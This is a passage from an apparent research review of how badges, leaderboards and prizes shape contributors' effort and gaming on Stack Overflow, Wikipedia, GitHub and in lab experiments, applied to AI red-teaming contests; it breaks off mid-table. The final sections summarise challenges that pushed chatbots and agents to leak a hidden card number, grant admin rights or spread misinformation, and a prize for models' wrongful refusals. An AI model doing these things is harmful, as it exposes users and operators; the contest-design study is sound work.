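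The experiment also tested whether people answer in order to unlock privileges. The badge model predicts that effort drops once someone crosses a threshold. Users whom an upvote carried over a privilege threshold were now further from the next one, so they should have answered less if privileges were their main motive. Instead, their chance of answering rose by 4.0 percentage points. It rose by 5.5 percentage points among users whom the upvote brought to within ten points of a threshold, but the difference between the two effects was not significant.

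Jiang then fitted a model of users' decisions to these data and simulated removing each motive. Without the social value of reputation, which in her model includes status, altruism and the pleasure of helping, the share of people contributing fell to 26% of its baseline. Without privileges, it fell only to 84%. The second figure is more uncertain because the model's estimate of how much people value privileges has a standard error about half as large as the estimate. Still, both the simulation and the raw comparison suggest that an organiser could remove many privileges and keep most of the contributions.

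Jiang argues that extra attention from upvotes played little part, because Stack Overflow's front page orders questions by recent activity, so one vote would hardly change what people saw there.

### Why nobody could game these awards

In all of these experiments, people learned about the reward after they had done the work. Gallus calls this an ex post reward, as opposed to an ex ante one, which is promised in advance. An editor who doesn't know that a barnstar is coming can't split one edit into five to win it. The experiments therefore measure whether recognition encourages people to come back. They can't show what people do when they know exactly how to earn points, as contributors on a leaderboard do.

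The Edelweiss page gave no criteria beyond being a new editor, so although winning once might lead someone to chase another star, they had little to aim at except being a better Wikipedian. The Stack Overflow users in Jiang's study knew what an upvote was worth, but they didn't know that a researcher would give them one.

An organiser can also announce an award and keep its criteria vague. *Rankings and Social Tournaments* (Barankay, 2011) describes an experiment by Kosfeld and Neckermann in which students entered data for three weeks. Performance was 12% higher among students who knew that the best performer would receive a public, symbolic award. The researchers did not make clear how they would choose the winner. This makes gaming harder, but contributors might reasonably distrust a contest whose rules they can't see.

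Surprise awards also differ from rankings in having no visible losers. The newcomers whom Gallus passed over probably never heard of the award. She could not randomise the second and third stars, because earlier winners would have noticed missing out and might have been discouraged. Everyone below the top of a leaderboard can see that they have missed out.

### Scores and leaderboards in Quizz

*Quizz* (Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich, 2014) varied the displays themselves. It used online advertisements to recruit unpaid people for short quizzes on subjects such as disease symptoms and film directors. Some questions were gold items, whose answers were already known, and the researchers hoped to learn the answers to the other questions from people who did well on the gold items.

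They measured contributions by information gain, which rewards both the number of answers and their accuracy. For a question with two options, a person who is right with probability *q* contributes, in bits,

IG = 1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂ (1 − *q*)

for each answer. Someone who guesses is right half the time and contributes nothing. At 90% accuracy an answer is worth 0.53 bits, and at 60% only 0.03, so it takes about 18 answers from the weaker person to match one from the stronger. The researchers multiply this value by the number of answers the person gives.

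Users saw different combinations of feedback, scores and leaderboards. The table converts the researchers' regression coefficients into percentages.

| What users saw | Answers | Correct answers | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer after each question | +15% | +15% | +23% |
| Their own information-gain score | +10% | +6% | +4% |
| Their own total of correct answers | +9% | +9% | −2% |
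| How many others got each question right | +3% | +4% | +10% |
| Leaderboard by percentage correct | −7% | −10% | −5% |
| Leaderboard by total correct | −1% (not significant) | −1% (not significant) | −2% |

Showing people a running total of their correct answers led them to give 9% more answers and 9% more correct answers, yet the information gain fell. An organiser who looked only at the number of correct answers would have missed this. Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich infer that the counter also encouraged less competent users to continue. Normally, people who did badly left after a few questions, which protected the data without anyone having to exclude them. A total that could only go up may have given them a reason to stay.

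When the researchers instead showed people their information gain as a score, all three outcomes improved. The problem was therefore what the display counted, rather than the fact that people saw a score. A red-teaming leaderboard that adds up successful attacks resembles the counter more than the information score, because it counts repeated attacks in full.

The leaderboards reduced information gain overall, although early in the project they strongly increased participation. Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich suspected that newcomers could easily rank high at first, but gave up once the top users had totals that nobody else could match. To test this, they compared the all-time leaderboard with one that covered only the previous week, and the weekly one led to more participation. They describe the experiment as small and report no effect size, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than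 of its size. It also measured only participation, and a weekly reset might attract weak users, as the counter did.

### When knowing one's rank helps and when it hurts

Barankay studied rank on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Workers earned five cents for answering four questions about a picture, regardless of accuracy. He first posted two jobs that were identical except that one promised feedback on the worker's rank for accuracy. The job without feedback attracted 254 people and the job with it 76. Yet about three-quarters of the workers he surveyed afterwards agreed that they wanted to know how they ranked. So if an organiser asks contributors whether they would like a leaderboard, their answers deserve little weight.

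He then invited workers back. A random half of them, 142 people, also learned their accuracy rank in the invitation, which stated that rank would not affect pay. Of these, 42% returned, compared with 62% of the 142 who received no rank. Returning workers described an average of 15.3 pictures if they had seen their rank and 19.6 if they had not, though part of that gap may reflect who chose to return. In total, the ranked group described about 900 pictures and the unranked group about 1,700, so ranking reduced output by nearly half. Barankay also reports that furniture salespeople who learned their rank in a companion experiment sold over 20% less, although their commission depended only on their own sales.

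Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013), in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, found the opposite effect on effort. They recruited 585 students in Rennes and Lyon for a dull task, turning numbers into letters over ten periods of up to two minutes each. Everyone received the same wage however much they did, and could read magazines instead of working. Students who saw no one else's results decoded 23.15 items per period, while those who saw how they ranked in a group of three decoded 28.84, or 25% more. Seeing their rank also cut the share of cases in which a student did nothing at all from 7.8% to 0.6%.

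The ease of leaving could explain much of this disagreement. Barankay's workers could respond to a disappointing rank by choosing another of the many jobs on the site. The students had come for a session of about 90 minutes and saw a new result every couple of minutes, so someone who disliked being last could try to raise their rank almost at once. Volunteers for AI evaluations are more like the workers because they can leave easily. Models of contests in which people hate losing also predict that some people will stay away, as most workers did when they could choose between the two jobs.

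Other experiments have had mixed results. *Invoking Social Comparison to Improve Performance by Ranking Employees* reports that ranking raised performance among university students and full-time employees, with a larger effect on people who were less averse to risk. Jin, Carman and Xie (2016), in *A Little Competition Never Hurt Anyone's Relevance Assessments*, found small gains in accuracy when paid labellers saw a leaderboard, though in their first two experiments no comparison between individual groups was statistically significant. Barankay cites a review of 131 studies in which feedback improved performance on average but worsened it in a third of them. An organiser would therefore do better to test a ranking on a random half of contributors than to assume that it will motivate them.

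### How many people pay to cheat for a better rank

The students in the French experiment knew how the ranking worked before they started, so the researchers could study gaming as well as effort. In one version, students could buy up to 20 units of output they had not produced. In another, they could pay to remove up to 20 units from each groupmate's total. Each unit bought or removed cost 5% of the period's wage, and students earned no money for a better rank. The table shows the average output per student in each period.

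| Condition | Decoded by students | After purchases or sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 23.15 | – |
| Ranking | 28.84 | – |
| Ranking, with output for sale | 28.14 | 28.99 |
| Ranking, with sabotage for sale | 25.51 | 25.09 |

When given the chance, about 35% of students bought false output at least once, and about 35% sabotaged someone at least once. Most did so only occasionally. In any one period, 15% bought output, spending over a quarter of their wage on it, and 7% paid for sabotage, spending over a fifth. In further sessions, the screen showed a gold medal for the best student in each group and a donkey hat for the worst. In those sessions, 41% bought output at least once and 51% sabotaged someone at least once.

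When sabotage was possible, students decoded about three fewer items per period, while the sabotage itself removed less than half an item on average. Charness and colleagues suggest that some people refused to work hard in such a hostile setting, and they found that victims worked less in later periods. The option to buy output had no such effect. On a platform where contributors can vote down or reject one another's submissions, honest people might similarly do less because they expect unfair treatment, even if it rarely happens.

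Students who had decoded more bought more false output, and those who paid to cheat tended to work harder in the next period. An organiser who looks for cheats among contributors with little genuine work would miss many of them. Saboteurs mostly targeted the person directly above them or someone with an equal score. When their groupmates came from the same school, students bought more false output but sabotaged them less.

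The share of red-teamers who cheat could be higher or lower than the third found in this experiment. Participants saw cheating on the screen as an ordinary option with a price and no penalty, whereas a real platform has rules, and people who break them may lose their accounts. On the other hand, real rankings can lead to jobs and prize money, and these students had nothing to gain except their place among three strangers.

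The experiment also can't measure how much of the cheating the ranking caused, because no group had the chance to cheat without seeing a ranking. Spite or boredom may explain some of the sabotage, but the choice of targets makes them an unlikely explanation for most of it, because a spiteful student would have had no particular reason to pick the groupmate one place above. Uncertainty about rivals' scores did little to deter students. When the researchers showed only approximate scores before the sabotage stage, half of the students still paid for sabotage at least once.

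### The missing measure is choice of topic

None of the researchers reported whether a reward changed the topics people worked on. Barankay and Charness and colleagues gave everyone a single task, so people could choose only how much of it to do. Quizz covered several subjects, but its comparison of displays measured only the number and quality of answers. Wikipedia editors and Stack Overflow users choose their own topics, but the researchers counted edits, returning editors and answers without breaking them down by subject. They would therefore have measured the same 60% gain from barnstars even if the awards had led editors to abandon obscure articles for popular ones.

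Gallus and Jiang did record different kinds of activity. In the month after the award, 19% of newcomers who received it joined talk page discussions, compared with 13% of the others, and 8% helped run Wikipedia, compared with 6%. On Stack Overflow, the upvote made recipients more likely to comment and to vote on other people's posts, and they asked no fewer questions. The extra effort doesn't seem to have displaced other useful work on the site.

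This is good news about surprise rewards, but it is a weak test of the multitask model, in which people neglect one task because another has become better rewarded. The Edelweiss award wasn't tied to any particular task. Jiang's upvote went to an answer, but it left the points rule unchanged, so users had no new reason to switch from asking to answering.

To test directly whether relative rewards affect what people choose to work on, the organiser of a red-teaming contest could offer a random half of the participants double points for, say, attacks on medical advice, and then compare how many attempts each half made on every other type of harm. The count should include failed attempts, because otherwise a shift in attention could look the same as a change in skill. Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence comes from sites that introduced badges or changed their points rules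 for everyone at once.

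## Natural experiments and activity logs from knowledge platforms

Question-and-answer sites and code repositories record almost everything their users do, sometimes for a decade or more. Unlike the experiments with surprise awards, these records show how people behave when they know exactly what will earn them a badge or a higher score. But people choose whether to pursue a reward, and activity on any site also rises and falls for other reasons, so researchers have to estimate what users would have done without the reward. Much of the disagreement between their findings comes from how they make this estimate.

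### Voting and editing around the day of a badge

Anderson and colleagues tested their badge model on Stack Overflow's logs from July 2008 to December 2010. They chose two badges for voting on other people's posts. Civic Duty requires 300 votes of any kind, and Electorate requires 600 votes on questions. Electorate also requires a minimum ratio of question votes to answer votes, but almost everyone who reached 600 question votes had already met it. Users can see how many votes they still need. Voting earns no reputation points, so points are unlikely to explain a surge in votes.

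The researchers aligned the winners' records on the day each person earned the badge, then averaged the activity on each day before and after. They included only people who had been active for at least 60 days both before and after that day, so that newcomers and leavers would not distort the averages. Voting climbed in the days before each badge, then dropped almost immediately to near its earlier level. People kept asking and answering questions at about the same rate, so they seem to have cast most of the extra votes during time when they would otherwise have been away from the site.

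Editing shows a similar pattern. Grant and Betts, in *Encouraging User Behaviour with Achievements*, compared Stack Overflow users' edits in the two months before they earned an editing badge with those in the two months after. Of the 2,726 people who earned a badge for 80 edits, 58.4% edited less afterwards. Among the 470 who earned a badge for 500 edits, 72.9% of the edits in those four months came before the badge.

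This comparison is weaker than it looks. Volunteers often lose interest in a site eventually, whether or not they have won anything. Anyone who wins a badge for 500 edits must also have been editing beforehand, but won't necessarily continue in the following months. Grant and Betts concede that their results do not prove intent, and they note that the user with the site's highest reputation collected badges as a side effect of regular activity.

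### Why badge day looks busy even if nobody wants the badge

*The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* describes a problem with aligning users' activity records on the day they earned a badge. People are more likely to pass a threshold on a day when they do a lot, so badge day will look unusually busy even among people who have never heard of the badge.

Suppose that the number of votes a user casts each day, *P*, varies at random around a steady average, and that the threshold is far away when they start. The researchers prove that the expected number of votes on the day the user crosses it is

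E[*P*] + Var[*P*]/E[*P*]

where E[*P*] is the user's average and Var[*P*] is the variance. Take someone who casts ten votes on a random half of her days and none on the rest. Her average is 5 and her variance is 25, so the formula gives ten votes on badge day, double her average. This has to be right, since she can't cross the threshold on a day when she casts no votes. Someone who casts exactly five votes every day has no variance and shows no bump.

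If each day's activity is independent of the last, this effect inflates only badge day itself, so it would not explain the longer rise in voting that Anderson and colleagues saw. Real people may be busy for several days in a row, during a holiday for example, which would spread the increase to neighbouring days, but it should spread about equally before and after the badge. A rise before the badge followed by a sudden fall is therefore better evidence of badge-chasing than the height of the peak.

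*One Size Does Not Fit All* (Yanovsky, Hoernle and colleagues, 2020) tests directly whether the surge in voting around the Electorate badge is an artefact, by centring the data on vote counts that earn no badge. Centring on each user's 610th vote instead of the 600th gave a much lower spike, and voting began to decline well before day 0. Centring on the 590th vote gave a curve much like the one for the 600th, possibly because many people cast both votes on the same day. If the whole surge were an artefact, the curves for the 610th and 600th votes should have looked the same, so at least part of it must be a response to the badge.

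### How many badge winners respond

An average can rise because everyone does slightly more or because a few people do far more. To tell these apart, *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* studied 6,916 people who earned the Electorate badge between January 2017 and April 2019. It counted each person's daily question votes for five weeks before and after the badge, and fitted three models to the counts. In the first, nobody responded to the badge. In the second, everyone responded equally, and in the third, the strength of the response varied from person to person. The third model best accounted for the votes of 1,381 people whose records were held back from the fitting.

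About 21% of the winners responded strongly, 42% showed little or no response, and the other 37% fell in between. At the peak, the strong responders cast about 15 more question votes a day than usual. If a fifth of the winners each cast 15 extra votes a day, the average across all winners rises by about three, which could easily be mistaken for a modest response by everyone.

After earning the badge, with no further reward for voting, most of the strong responders almost stopped voting on questions. Anderson and colleagues had predicted that each person would return to their preferred level, not fall below it. The strong responders may have grown tired of voting, or they may never have been much interested in it, in which case their true preferred level was close to zero and the estimate from the weeks before the badge was too high. Ten weeks of data aren't enough to tell.

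The same researchers paid 70 Stack Overflow users $10 each to answer a survey. About 24% gave badges as a reason for taking part, compared with 50% for reputation and 87% for increasing their own knowledge. Among those who voted, only 13% named a voting badge as a motive. Some people may not like to admit wanting badges, and few respondents had probably cast 600 question votes. Still, the survey and the logs both suggest that badges strongly motivate only a minority.

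To look for differences between people in another way, Yanovsky and colleagues took everyone who had earned Stack Overflow's silver badge for 80 edits and sorted them by how much they usually edited.

| Usual activity | People | After the silver badge |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one edit a week | 11,220 | Returned to their earlier level |
| About one to eight edits a week | 2,499 | Settled slightly above their earlier level |
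| More than eight edits a week | 657 | Kept editing at a high rate for weeks |

The researchers suggest that the badge spurred lasting activity among the busiest group. But they appear to have grouped people by their whole history on the site, including the period after the badge, so people who kept editing heavily after winning it were more likely to end up in the busiest group. The same problem affects their finding that people who later won the gold badge, for 500 edits, mostly stayed as active or became more active after winning silver. Winning gold took another 420 edits, so this group left out everyone who stopped before then.

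When Yanovsky and colleagues applied the method from the Electorate study, they classed about 38% of the middle group but only about 12% of the busiest group as responding to the badge. This fits poorly with the idea that badges act as a catalyst, and suggests that the most prolific contributors would have contributed anyway, while badges have more influence on moderately active people. Evaluators should therefore be careful about judging a ranking's effect by the people at the top.

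### What happens when a site launches a badge

Researchers can study the launch of a badge instead of aligning users' records by the day each user earned it. Everyone becomes able to earn the badge on the same date, and nobody chose that date in response to a particular user's activity. *Gamifying with badges* (Bornfeld and Rafaeli, 2017) examined 22 launches on three large sites in the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow, and reports that most had the desired effect.

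Kusmierczyk and Gomez-Rodriguez (2017), in *Harnessing Natural Experiments to Quantify the Causal Effect of Badges*, criticise that work for relying on total counts and for correcting for ordinary swings in activity in an ad hoc way. They studied three badges that Stack Overflow launched in 2010, each of which rewarded doing something for the first time:

- Tag Editor, for writing or editing the description of a tag (the labels, such as programming languages, that users attach to questions).
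- Investor, for offering a bounty on someone else's question.
- Promoter, for offering a bounty on one's own question.

A badge for a single action has no run-up to measure. The researchers instead looked at how long people waited before acting. For each user, they noted the date on which the user had enough reputation to take the action and the date on which they first took it. In the simplest version of the method, the rate of first actions before the launch is

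λ₀ = first actions before the launch ÷ total time that eligible users had spent waiting

and λ₁ is the same ratio for the period after the launch. A fuller version lets some users be keener than others. This matters because the keenest people act early and drop out of the count, leaving a less eager group behind.

They then repeated the calculation for many invented launch dates. If the change at the real launch was no bigger than the changes at the invented ones, it was probably an ordinary swing. Only 0.4% of the invented dates gave stronger evidence of a change than the real date for Tag Editor, and only 1.7% did for Investor. For both badges, the rate of first actions rose more than fourfold, which cut the average wait by about three-quarters. Promoter's launch did not stand out, since 31% of the invented dates gave stronger evidence.

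Kusmierczyk and Gomez-Rodriguez think the difference depends on how attractive the action already was. Let *p* be the benefit of an action to the user, *c* its cost, *v* the value of the badge and ω the least net benefit that would persuade the user to act. The user acts if

*p* − *c* + *v* > ω

Someone who badly wants an answer to their own question will offer a bounty with or without a badge, so adding the badge's value, *v*, makes little difference. Describing a tag takes effort and mostly helps other people, so a small extra reward can be enough to persuade someone to do it. This explanation is sensible, but the researchers devised it to explain only three badges, and many other explanations could fit them too.

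The invented dates also can't rule out another change at the same time as the launch. Stack Overflow let users write tag descriptions in July 2010 and introduced the Tag Editor badge shortly afterwards. Only 93 of the 6,396 people then eligible had written one before the badge appeared, and some of the later increase may have come from people discovering the new feature. The method can detect an unusual change but can't identify its cause. It also picked up a significant rise in bounties on other people's questions around October and November 2010, when there was no launch. Users had found ways to profit from offering bounties and had started discussing them.

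### What happens when a site moves the goal

In February 2007, a German question-and-answer community restructured its badges and put many users further from their next one. Kundisch and von Rechenberg (2016), in *Does the Framing of Progress Towards Virtual Rewards Matter?*, compared what 650 of these users did in the seven days before and after the change. Users sent back to the start contributed more, while those sent back only half-way contributed less. The increase is unexpected because effort generally rises as a badge gets closer, so one would expect both large and small setbacks to discourage people.

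The researchers' explanation is based on how the site displayed progress, as the amount already completed. The second task out of a hundred doubles a person's total, while the fifty-first adds only 2% and leaves nearly half the work to do. They argue that people are more motivated when they compare each step with a small quantity, whether that is the work done or the work left.

One strength of the study is that users did not choose their own setbacks. However, the size of a setback presumably depended on how many points someone already had, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A week is also short enough that the novelty of a fresh start could have affected the result. The result gives better grounds for doubting that a distant goal always discourages people than for resetting contributors' scores.

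### GitHub's removal of its streak counters

GitHub, a site where programmers store code and work on it together, used to show each user's current and longest streaks of consecutive days with a contribution on their profile. On 19 May 2016, GitHub removed both counters without warning, so users could not have adjusted their behaviour in advance. In *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020) used the records of 433,138 developers to see what changed.

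The table compares streaks that began on Mondays in the first ten weeks of 2016 and of 2017, which keeps the season the same. The other rows compare the year before the change with the year after.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of streaks longer than 14 days | Nearly 26 days | 22 days |
| Share of 14-day streaks that went on past 100 days | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Share of days with only one contribution, in streaks of 60 days or more | 36% | 32% |
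| Share of contributions made at weekends, all developers | 21.88% | 21.79% |
| Share of contributions made at weekends, developers with a streak of 20 days or more | 24.33% | 23.99% |

The clearest result is that very long streaks became less than half as common after GitHub removed its streak counters. Moldon and colleagues also found that the share of developers on a streak fell unusually sharply right after the removal, although those already past 200 days did not react at once. GitHub kept a coloured calendar of each developer's activity, so people could still show off a steady record. Removing every sign of regular work might have had a larger effect.

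Some developers seem to have been doing just enough to maintain their streaks. Before the change, more than 40% of days towards the end of long streaks had only one contribution, compared with roughly 36% afterwards. Moldon and colleagues doubt that this work was very useful, but they did not measure its quality, and a single contribution could be anything from a corrected typo to the result of a hard day's debugging.

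The weekend result is less certain. In a model that allows for a trend over time, the estimated drop in the weekend share is 9.9 percentage points when comparing one week on either side of the removal, but only 2.4 points when comparing three. The year-long comparison in the table shows a fall of 0.09 points. When the researchers tested made-up removal dates, they found no drop as large earlier in 2016, but found similar ones in September and October. The counters may have kept some people working at weekends, though probably not many, or the immediate effect may have faded.

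Moldon and colleagues also argue that the counters encouraged friends to keep up with one another. Before the change, 38.6% of developers who had achieved a streak of at least eight days had a mutual contact who had done the same. In the year after it, the figure was 26.5%. Some fall was inevitable because streaks had become rarer. The earlier figure was 2.2 times what chance would produce, and the later one was 1.9 times. For streaks of at least 32 days, the ratio rose slightly, from about nine to about ten. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers used developers' entire past for the first period and only 12 months for the second. The evidence for peer pressure is therefore much weaker than the evidence that people abandoned long streaks.

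Some developers kept up their streaks without the counters. The researchers identified about 1,600 people who had copied the materials for a challenge to write code 100 days in a row. Many of them abandoned their streaks when GitHub removed the counters, but others still reached 100 days, and many of those stopped within five days of doing so. They had a definite goal and could record their progress in their own journal, so they did not need GitHub's counter.

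### Hurried edits

Most studies of badges count actions without assessing their quality. Wang, Chen and Hassan (2018) came closer to doing so in *How Do Users Revise Answers on Technical Q&A Websites?*, which covers 3,871,966 revisions to 2,377,692 Stack Overflow answers. If someone makes an answer worse, another user can roll it back to an earlier version. Rollbacks are a rough sign of unwanted edits, although counting them leaves out bad edits that nobody notices.

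People made far more revisions than usual on the days they earned badges. Some of that surge must occur because people are more likely to cross a badge threshold on a busy day. A more informative finding is that revisions were more likely to be rolled back if their author had made an unusually large number that day. On such days, people also tended to make small changes, and changes to text. Correcting a comma and repairing faulty code each count as one revision, so someone hurrying to reach 500 revisions has good reason to choose small corrections.

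The study doesn't prove that the badge caused the bad edits. A person might rush through fifty answers because they have a free afternoon, and make just as many mistakes. Comparing busy days just before a badge with equally busy days far from one would separate the effect of haste from that of badge-chasing.

Wang and colleagues also found that 25% of users made no further revisions after receiving their first badge for revising. Some of these users may have wanted only the badge, but many volunteers try an activity and then give it up. An organiser shouldn't attribute the whole 25% to the badge without knowing how many would have stopped at the same point anyway.

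### Voting rings and other ways to fake a reputation

Outright cheating is harder to study, because Stack Overflow does not publish who voted for whom and erases the records of users it bans. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues began by searching two of the network's discussion sites for the phrase "voting ring". They found 8,551 posts and read a random sample of 1,697, of which 74 described a way of gaming the system.

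| Kind of gaming | How it works |
|---|---|
| Voting ring | Friends upvote one another's posts, sometimes after asking and answering trivial questions among themselves |
| Bounty gaming | An asker gives the bounty to a friend instead of the best answerer, or offers one to attract upvotes worth more than it cost |
| Revenge voting | Someone votes down a person's posts because of a grudge |
| Badge hunting | Friends vote a question down and its answer up, to earn a badge for a good answer to a bad question |
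| Edit gaming | A user makes many meaningless edits, each worth two points if accepted |
| Closing ring | A group flags someone's posts so that moderators will close them |

Revenge voting and closing rings lower a rival's standing, much like the sabotage in the laboratory experiment with French students. One victim feared that lower scores would keep good questions from standing out in searches, which would also hurt readers. Edit gaming resembles the small revisions that Wang and colleagues counted. It is hard to distinguish from collecting easy points, since a user who fixes 200 commas has broken no obvious rule.

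Voting rings came up most often, as one would expect from a search for "voting ring". Mazloomzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that other search terms might have turned up more posts. The list is good evidence that these tactics exist, but the counts are weak evidence of which is most common.

They then tried to detect cheats from public data. Their first method searched 21,072 people who had exchanged answers with at least one other user for closed groups whose members answered only one another. The most accurate version flagged groups with at least eight such answers, all posted within 24 hours of the question. It found 37 groups with 111 members in total. Stack Overflow had cancelled votes for 73% of these people, which suggests that most of them were cheats.

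So about 0.5% of the people in this pool belonged to a conspicuous ring. The true share of cheats could be higher, because some had already lost their accounts and others would have answered a few strangers to avoid detection. Stack Overflow also seems to catch obvious rings quickly. In 80% of the flagged groups where it had cancelled votes for at least one member, it did so before the group finished posting.

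The second method flagged people whose reputation had grown exceptionally fast. In a sample of those who gained more than 130 times the average over three months, 87% had at some time lost points to a vote cancellation. A cancellation doesn't prove fraud, because Stack Overflow also cancels votes when the voter closes their account. Someone with thousands of upvotes will probably lose a few this way without doing anything wrong. The researchers therefore call these people "probable" frauds.

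The number of points lost was also small. Probable frauds found by the first method had lost 260 points on average, compared with an average reputation of 5,501. Those found by the second had lost 147, compared with 19,190. There were some extreme cases, including a user who lost 1,820 points in one day. The evidence suggests that blatant cheating affects a small part of most people's scores, but we can't tell from it how much subtler cheating goes unnoticed.

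A few reputation points can still matter when a user is close to the threshold for a privilege. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues quote a case in which a user with a high reputation placed bounties on three questions to reward a friend's existing answers, so that the friend would have enough points for moderation privileges. An AI project that lets its top contributors approve other people's reports would create the same temptation.

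### How rewards change what people work on

The clearest evidence about task selection comes from the two badges that rewarded something specific. In the days before people earned Electorate, they cast more votes on questions and fewer on answers. Anderson and colleagues also grouped users by how many votes of each kind they had already cast, and calculated how often their next action was a vote on a question. They subtracted each group's existing tendency, since people who had mostly voted on questions tended to keep doing so. After this adjustment, users still shifted towards voting on questions as they approached 600 question votes.

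Unlike the daily averages, this analysis follows people from one action to the next, so it doesn't matter that they tend to cross thresholds on busy days. The result supports the multitask model, but the shift was between two very similar one-click tasks. People might be less willing to move from a familiar kind of work to an unfamiliar one.

The Tag Editor badge moved people towards work that few others wanted to do, even though it rewarded descriptions of all tags equally. Kusmierczyk and Gomez-Rodriguez compared how quickly users wrote descriptions for popular and obscure tags. After the badge launched, the rate rose about tenfold for the less popular half of all tags but didn't change for the most popular 1%, presumably because people were already willing to describe those.

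This is encouraging for an evaluator who wants testers to look at neglected kinds of harm, but the improvement did not last. The researchers simulated what would have happened without the badge and found that the actual number of described tags grew faster than the simulated number for only a short time. Their explanation is that the badge was valuable enough to get users to describe moderately obscure tags but not the most obscure ones, so its effect faded once the moderately obscure tags had descriptions. A badge for a first attempt also gives users no reason to continue after they earn it.

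People may also choose between badges. Yanovsky and colleagues examined 2,676 users who had won the gold badges for both voting and editing. The most common order was silver for voting, silver for editing, gold for voting, then gold for editing. The researchers infer that these users kept pursuing whichever badge was closest. But people who ignored badges would probably win them in the same order, since a vote takes one click while an edit requires opening a separate screen and changing something. Either way, these users' choices affected the site a great deal, because this small group made about 43% of all edits.

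Stack Overflow's recent rule changes could provide a better test. Until the company introduced free votes in 2025 and opened public chat in 2026, newcomers who only wanted to vote or chat had a reason to post trivial questions or hasty answers to earn reputation. If many people did this, the share of poor first posts should have fallen after the changes, and by more than it did around arbitrary dates when the rules did not change. Researchers would also need to check that the company had not changed anything else for newcomers at the same time.

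## Records of AI red-teaming contests

Red-teaming contests last from a weekend to a few months, whereas Stack Overflow's logs cover years of voting and editing. The contest records are still informative because organisers usually publish the scoring rules, so researchers can work out which attacks would have earned the most points and compare them with what contestants did. However, none of the contests below had a comparison group without a ranking.

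### What people chose to attack at DEF CON

In the 2023 DEF CON contest, people signed up for 50-minute sessions and chose from 21 challenges. Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023) describes how the organisers arranged the challenges like a *Jeopardy* game board and projected the current rankings on a large screen. Getting a chatbot to defame a celebrity or make false claims about political history earned 20 points, and getting it to show bias against a group of people earned 50.

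According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the chatbots. They submitted 6,384 of these, and the judges accepted 2,702. The slides give an acceptance rate of 45.39%, but 2,702 is 42.3% of 6,384. The higher figure might be an average of the rates for the separate challenges, which would give a rarely chosen challenge as much weight as a popular one.

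The table shows nine of the challenges, with acceptance rates from ITPro Today.

| Challenge | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | More than half |
| Bad math | 1,668 | 76% |
| Grant administrator rights on a company network | 1,378 | More than half |
| Geographic misinformation | 1,069 | 61% |
| Call one group of people less valuable than others | 773 | 24% |
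| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |
| Legal misinformation | 435 | 45% |
| Citizen rights misinformation | 275 | – |
| Overcorrection (treating a minority and a majority group inconsistently) | 191 | 40% |

The credit card challenge drew 12 times as many conversations as the overcorrection challenge. Difficulty explains part of this, since the four most popular challenges in the table all had acceptance rates above 50%. But the two challenges with the lowest rates drew more conversations than legal misinformation or overcorrection, which were easier. Conversation counts also reflect persistence as well as popularity, because someone who keeps failing at a hard challenge may start several conversations.

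Point values explain less, since the 50-point bias challenge drew about as many conversations as the 20-point political misinformation challenge, which had 741. The low chance of success doesn't fully explain this, because a bias submission still earned 12 points on average at a 24% acceptance rate. A 20-point challenge would have needed a 60% acceptance rate to match that.

Whether a challenge's position on the board affected its popularity is harder to test. If the slides list the challenges in the order contestants saw them, the credit card challenge came first and bad math third. However, citizen rights misinformation came fourth and was the second least popular, while the network challenge came twentieth and was the third most popular. Across all 21 challenges, the rank correlation between position and popularity is only about 0.13.

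The counts fit better with how easily a contestant could prove success. Five challenges required false information that a judge could check against Wikipedia, and these averaged 511 conversations each, compared with 932 for the other 16. Overcorrection required two inconsistent answers side by side, and multilingual inconsistencies, with 414 conversations, required a second language. Someone looking for a credit card number could usually tell at once whether they had found it. The multitask model also predicts that people will favour work whose results are easy to score. But this explanation came from looking at the counts, so it needs testing on another contest.

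The leaderboard may have had little effect on which challenges people chose, since anyone with only 50 minutes has a good reason to pick one with a quick and obvious result. Some people also came with their own questions. CyberScoop interviewed the leader of a Tulsa arts nonprofit, who asked about Oklahoma's racial history because he worried about what students there would learn from chatbots. Another contestant compared answers in English and German and still finished in the top ten.

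### How one person took two of the top scores

One student entered the contest five times and achieved two of the four winning scores, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* (2023). Entering several times improves a person's best score even if only luck varies between attempts, and five sessions also gave this student up to 250 minutes of practice. The contest aimed to recruit a broad range of people, and about 2,500 were queuing before the doors opened on the first day, so a repeat entry may have taken a seat from someone with different ideas.

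The three official winners scored 510, 440 and 360 points. Together they had 58 accepted submissions, about 2% of the total, so the most competitive people had little effect on the overall data. The time limit probably explains much of this. Contributions have been far more uneven in online contests that run for weeks.

### What the 2025 agent contest paid for

The AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge in spring 2025 was one of these. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Contestants tried to make AI agents, systems that can use tools such as email and databases, carry out 44 forbidden behaviours. The organisers called each success a break. The rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* divide the prize money as follows.

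| Prize | Total | What it rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Total-breaks leaderboards | $86,000 | Breaking the most behaviours, in a given week or overall |
| Quantity pools | $45,000 | Each break, with an equal share of the pool |
| First-break bounties | $25,800 | Being first to break all of a wave's behaviours on one model ($300 each time) |
| Over-refusals | $10,000 | Finding harmless requests that models wrongly refused ($500 each for 20 people) |
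| First-time breakers | $5,000 | A newcomer's first success ($100 each for 50 people) |

Over three-quarters of the money therefore depended on the number of breaks. A break of the hardest behaviour counted no more than a break of the easiest, which gave contestants a reason to concentrate on weak models. However, the organisers counted only one break per contestant for each combination of model and behaviour, so after breaking a behaviour on a weak model, a contestant had to try another behaviour or model to earn more.

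The results in Gray Swan (2025) suggest that people did move on. This table shows five of the 22 models.

| Model | Attempts | Breaks | Attempts per break |
|---|---|---|---|
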